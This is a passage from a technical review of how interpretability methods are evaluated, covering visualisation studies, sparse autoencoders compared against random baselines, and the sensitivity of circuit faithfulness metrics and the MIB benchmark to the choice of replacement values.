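| GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 or 89 million parameters | Architecture, training recipe, types of layer sampled |
| ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 | 1 or 400 million training images | Training task (labels or captions) |
| ResNet-50 and robust ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | Accuracy |

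The way a study selects units also affects its average score. Zimmermann and colleagues picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, because most units in convolutional networks are in later layers. Suppose people score 90% on an early layer of 64 units and 70% on a late layer of 2,048. Sampling by layer gives an average of 80%, while sampling by unit gives 70.6%. In the two CLIP models, a unit's score depended strongly on its layer. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder. An average over layers would hide this interaction between training data and layer.

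Synthetic images of units were significantly more useful for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one, but photographs were not. Similarly, adversarial training improved the localisation of attribution maps only for gradient methods. Activation maximisation also follows the gradient, so cleaner gradients can produce clearer pictures of units that are no easier to understand. The evidence on units comes from one pair of networks, and the two transformers had no synthetic images because researchers have not agreed on a method for making them.

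All these scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which the two test photographs are among the most and least activating in the dataset. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, Zimmermann and colleagues also took test photographs from less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. The size of a unit's drop was only weakly related to its score on the easy task. A comparison of models or units at one level of difficulty therefore may not hold at another, and nobody ran the harder versions on the other seven models.

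### When the picture and the unit's behaviour come apart

A visualisation can also be unrelated to what the unit does on photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that their visualisations showed arbitrary pictures. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7% in one case and did not change in another. The alterations work because activation maximisation produces images unlike any photograph, so a network can treat the two differently. An outside auditor who receives a finished model therefore can't rely on its visualisations.

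To see whether something similar happens in an ordinary network, Geirhos and colleagues visualised the output units of Inception V1, each of which stands for a known class. They fed these images back into the network and compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs. If $s$ is the rank correlation between two sets of activations, their score is

$$\frac{s_{\text{visualisation, same class}} - s_{\text{photos, different classes}}}{s_{\text{photos, same class}} - s_{\text{photos, different classes}}}$$

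A visualisation of "cat" scores 1 if the network processes it and a cat photograph as similarly as it processes two cat photographs. It scores 0 if the similarity is no greater than between photographs of a cat and an aeroplane. The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and then they rose.

The familiar shift away from training data also occurs in images meant to explain the network. The result undermines the assumption that the network processes these images and photographs in the same way when it classifies them as "cat". It doesn't prove that the images show the wrong features, because an image that isolated one feature perfectly would also lack much of what photographs contain.

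Even a perfect search for the image that activates a unit most strongly leaves most of the unit's behaviour undetermined. Between 0 and 1, the functions $x$ and $x^9$ both have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, but at $x = 0.8$ they give 0.8 and 0.13. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing where the extremes are cannot guarantee better predictions elsewhere than always guessing the halfway value. A guarantee has to cover the worst case, so the proof is compatible with the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured on extreme photographs. The near-chance results on less extreme photographs suggest that the problem also arises in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses and other methods to test them.

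### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

The human studies assume that each feature has a unit of its own. A network may instead represent more features than it has units, by giving each feature a direction across many units. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. This small second network rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a sum of a few active terms:

$$z = \sigma(W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b'$$

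The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry $z_j$, called a latent, has a direction $d_j$. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping few latents active.

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers automate the writing and scoring of descriptions. A language model reads the passages that activate a latent most and writes a description, such as "words about deadlines". A model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other text. High accuracy means the latent is easy to describe, but it may have been easy to describe before the network learned anything.

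Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on several versions of each model:

| Version | What the model keeps |
|---|---|
| Trained | Everything |
| Random weights at the trained scale | The mean and variance of each weight matrix |
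| Original starting weights | The architecture and the scale before training |
| Trained weights with noise as input | The learned weights, but no stable link between a word and its vector |

For the largest model, description scores were similar for the trained and random versions, and near chance for the noise version. The score can therefore be used to detect an absence of structure, but not to determine whether structure came from training.

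Defenders of autoencoders can reply that a random network has real structure to find, which comes from the text. Suppose the word vectors are $h = Ds$, where only a few entries of $s$ are active at once. A random layer $W$ turns them into

$$Wh = (WD)\,s$$

The directions have changed but the sparse list $s$ has not, so an autoencoder can still recover $s$, and its description of the random network would be correct. Heap and colleagues make this point themselves and show in toy experiments that random layers may even increase sparsity. Yona and Greenfeld defended attribution maps similarly, arguing that a trained and a random network may both respond to the only object in the picture.

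The trained and random models did differ in how specific their latents were. Heap and colleagues measured this using the entropy of each latent's activation over different words. A latent that responds only to "Paris" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight capital cities has 3 bits, but both could get a perfect description score. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, while latents in the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. Entropy alone doesn't measure meaning, because the noise version had high entropy throughout.

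The result also depends on the models and data. In the smaller Pythia models, the random versions had relatively low description scores. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which the scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models, and a study of chess models in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure after training. The autoencoders in the Pythia study grew with the models, so the narrower gap at 6.9 billion parameters could come from the larger autoencoder, the larger model, or both.

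### Random parts inside the autoencoder

A researcher can also randomise the tool that explains the language model instead of the model itself. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B but restricted what the autoencoders could learn. One version froze the directions $d_j$ at random values, and another froze the encoder weights $W$. A softer version let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

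The first column of scores below is for the JumpReLU autoencoder design and the second is for the BatchTopK design. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. The editing test swaps latents to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

| Version | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
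| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Directions frozen at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder frozen at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. For most tests this is true only of the soft version, and "near random" allows a lot of learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

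$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v$$

where $r$ is the random start and $v$ is any perpendicular direction of length 1. The model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The learned part can therefore give $d$ a similarity of about 0.6 to a feature that was unrelated to $r$, roughly 30 times the typical chance value. The frozen versions are the stricter controls, and they do clearly worse on reconstruction and editing.

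The autoencoder with frozen directions matched the fully trained one on a test that picks the single latent that best predicts a property such as sentiment. Both scored 0.70 at one setting. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with 73,728 latents to choose from, some will track almost any property by chance. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder learned anything.

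They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The recovered directions were almost all among the most common, and at the experiment's frequencies, the top 7% to 9% account for about 50% to 59% of all activations. An autoencoder could therefore be useful for frequent features and still miss most of the rare ones, which may be the ones a safety researcher is looking for. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43% of the directions under the same conditions, and nearly all of them when they were equally common.

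Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics rather than of autoencoders in general. They cite evidence that an autoencoder's latents depend on its own random initialisation. A comparison between two language models therefore needs several autoencoders per model as well as several trained models.

### Circuits and the choice of replacement

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and often of the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out a task. In the best-studied example, GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Ann". To test the circuit, a researcher replaces the activations of everything outside it, which is called ablation, and checks how much of the model's preference for "Ann" remains:

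$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{logit gap between "Ann" and "Tom", circuit only}}{\text{logit gap between "Ann" and "Tom", full model}} \times 100\%$$

The value that replaces a component's output plays the same role as the baseline in an attribution method. Suppose a component outputs 5 for every sentence and the model adds this to the rest of its calculation. Replacing the 5 with zero changes the result by 5, so the component seems important. Replacing it with the component's average output, or with its output on another sentence, changes nothing.

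*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) kept the published GPT-2 circuit fixed and varied the faithfulness test. The original study had reported a faithfulness of 87%. Replacing connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Using activations from another sentence instead of averages tended to lower it, as did making replacements at every word position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below zero.

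The circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. If the full model's gaps on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, averaging the gaps first gives $2/2.25 = 89\%$. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method also gave higher scores for the GPT-2 circuit. Scores varied so widely between sentences that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

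The values used to replace a network's activations can determine which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers compiled from a program, so the algorithm is known exactly. In one, a connection carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every input, so swapping in activations from another input preserves this information, while zeros destroy it. Earlier researchers had defined the true circuit by zero ablation, so three search algorithms based on swapping seemed to miss part of it. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues defined it by swapping.

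Miller and colleagues recommend choosing the replacement to suit the question. They recommend zeros for including the mechanism that makes GPT-2 produce a name at all, and averages over similar sentences for studying which of the two names it produces. Zeros and random noise also push the model further from its usual activations, so a large effect may partly result from the unfamiliar values themselves.

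### A benchmark with fixed replacements

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark removes some of this freedom. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, pair every input with a fixed alternative input, which supplies the replacement activations for every method. They measure faithfulness $f$ relative to a model with everything replaced, much like the earlier correction that used an empty input. To avoid judging a method at one arbitrary circuit size, they keep different fractions $k$ of the connections and calculate the distance from perfect faithfulness:

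$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

Random circuits, used as a control, scored between 0.68 and 0.75, while the best methods usually scored below 0.1 (lower is better). A method called information flow routes did worse than random in three of eleven combinations of task and model.

The integral gives large circuits most of the weight. A method whose circuits failed completely at every size up to 5% of the connections but worked perfectly from 10% upwards would still score about 0.07. Small differences between the leading methods are therefore weak evidence of which one finds the best small circuit, the kind a person would want to read.

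Fixing the replacements also favours methods that search with the same ones. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection. Mueller and colleagues ran it with different replacements during the search:

| Replacement during the search | Names task, GPT-2 (CMD, lower is better) | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 (CMD, lower is better) | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) |
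|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from the paired input | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Average activations | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.78 |

The paired inputs gave the better CMD in all eleven combinations of task and model. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the search then resembles the test. On the one model built around a known circuit, averages did slightly better. The large advantage of paired inputs elsewhere may therefore reflect the match between search and test more than a better account of the model. Deletion tests had the same problem because the fill value favoured methods with a similar baseline.

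The benchmark's other track looks for variables, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question, inside a layer's activations. A researcher swaps the candidate features between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as predicted. These are the percentages of successful swaps for the answer variable in Gemma-2 on easy science questions:

| What the researcher swaps | Average over layers | Best layer |
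|---|---|---|
| Directions learned for this task (DAS) | 88 | 94 |
| Selected neurons | 82 | 99 |
| Selected autoencoder latents | 70 | 89 |
| The whole activation vector | 63 | 100 |

The ranking of the methods almost reverses if each uses its best layer, so the choice of layer is a confound here too. Swapping everything works well where a layer carries little information besides the answer, but it can't separate the answer from other variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its directions by maximising the same score on training data, so its lead over autoencoders also reflects supervision. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder latents is fairer, because the same procedure selected both, and the latents were generally no better across the benchmark.

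*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports large improvements on this track from methods that use nonlinear functions to find the variables. A more flexible method has more ways to raise the score it was trained on, so running it on a randomly initialised model would be a useful control. For circuits, combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

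### What doesn't transfer from attribution maps

The ranking of attribution methods on images is poor evidence about tools for internal units. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients over several steps, finds circuits better than a single gradient does. On the names task, it lowered the CMD for Qwen-2.5 from 0.15 to 0.02. But CMD measures how a circuit behaves under replacement, so a low CMD doesn't mean that the same formula gives the best heatmap. Localisation scores also have no direct equivalent for internal units, because no outline shows where a language model should store the answer to a question.

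Unfamiliar inputs are also less of a problem inside a network. A tester who deletes part of a photograph has to make up a replacement, but a tester who replaces an activation can use a value the model produced for another input. The combination of values may still be new to the model, for example if an early component's value comes from a sentence about Ann and a later component's value comes from a sentence about Tom.

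Compiled models are a stronger test than most images with known answers, because their designers know both the algorithm and the data. But these models are tiny, and a method that recovers a hand-written program may fail on a network that learned its own solution.
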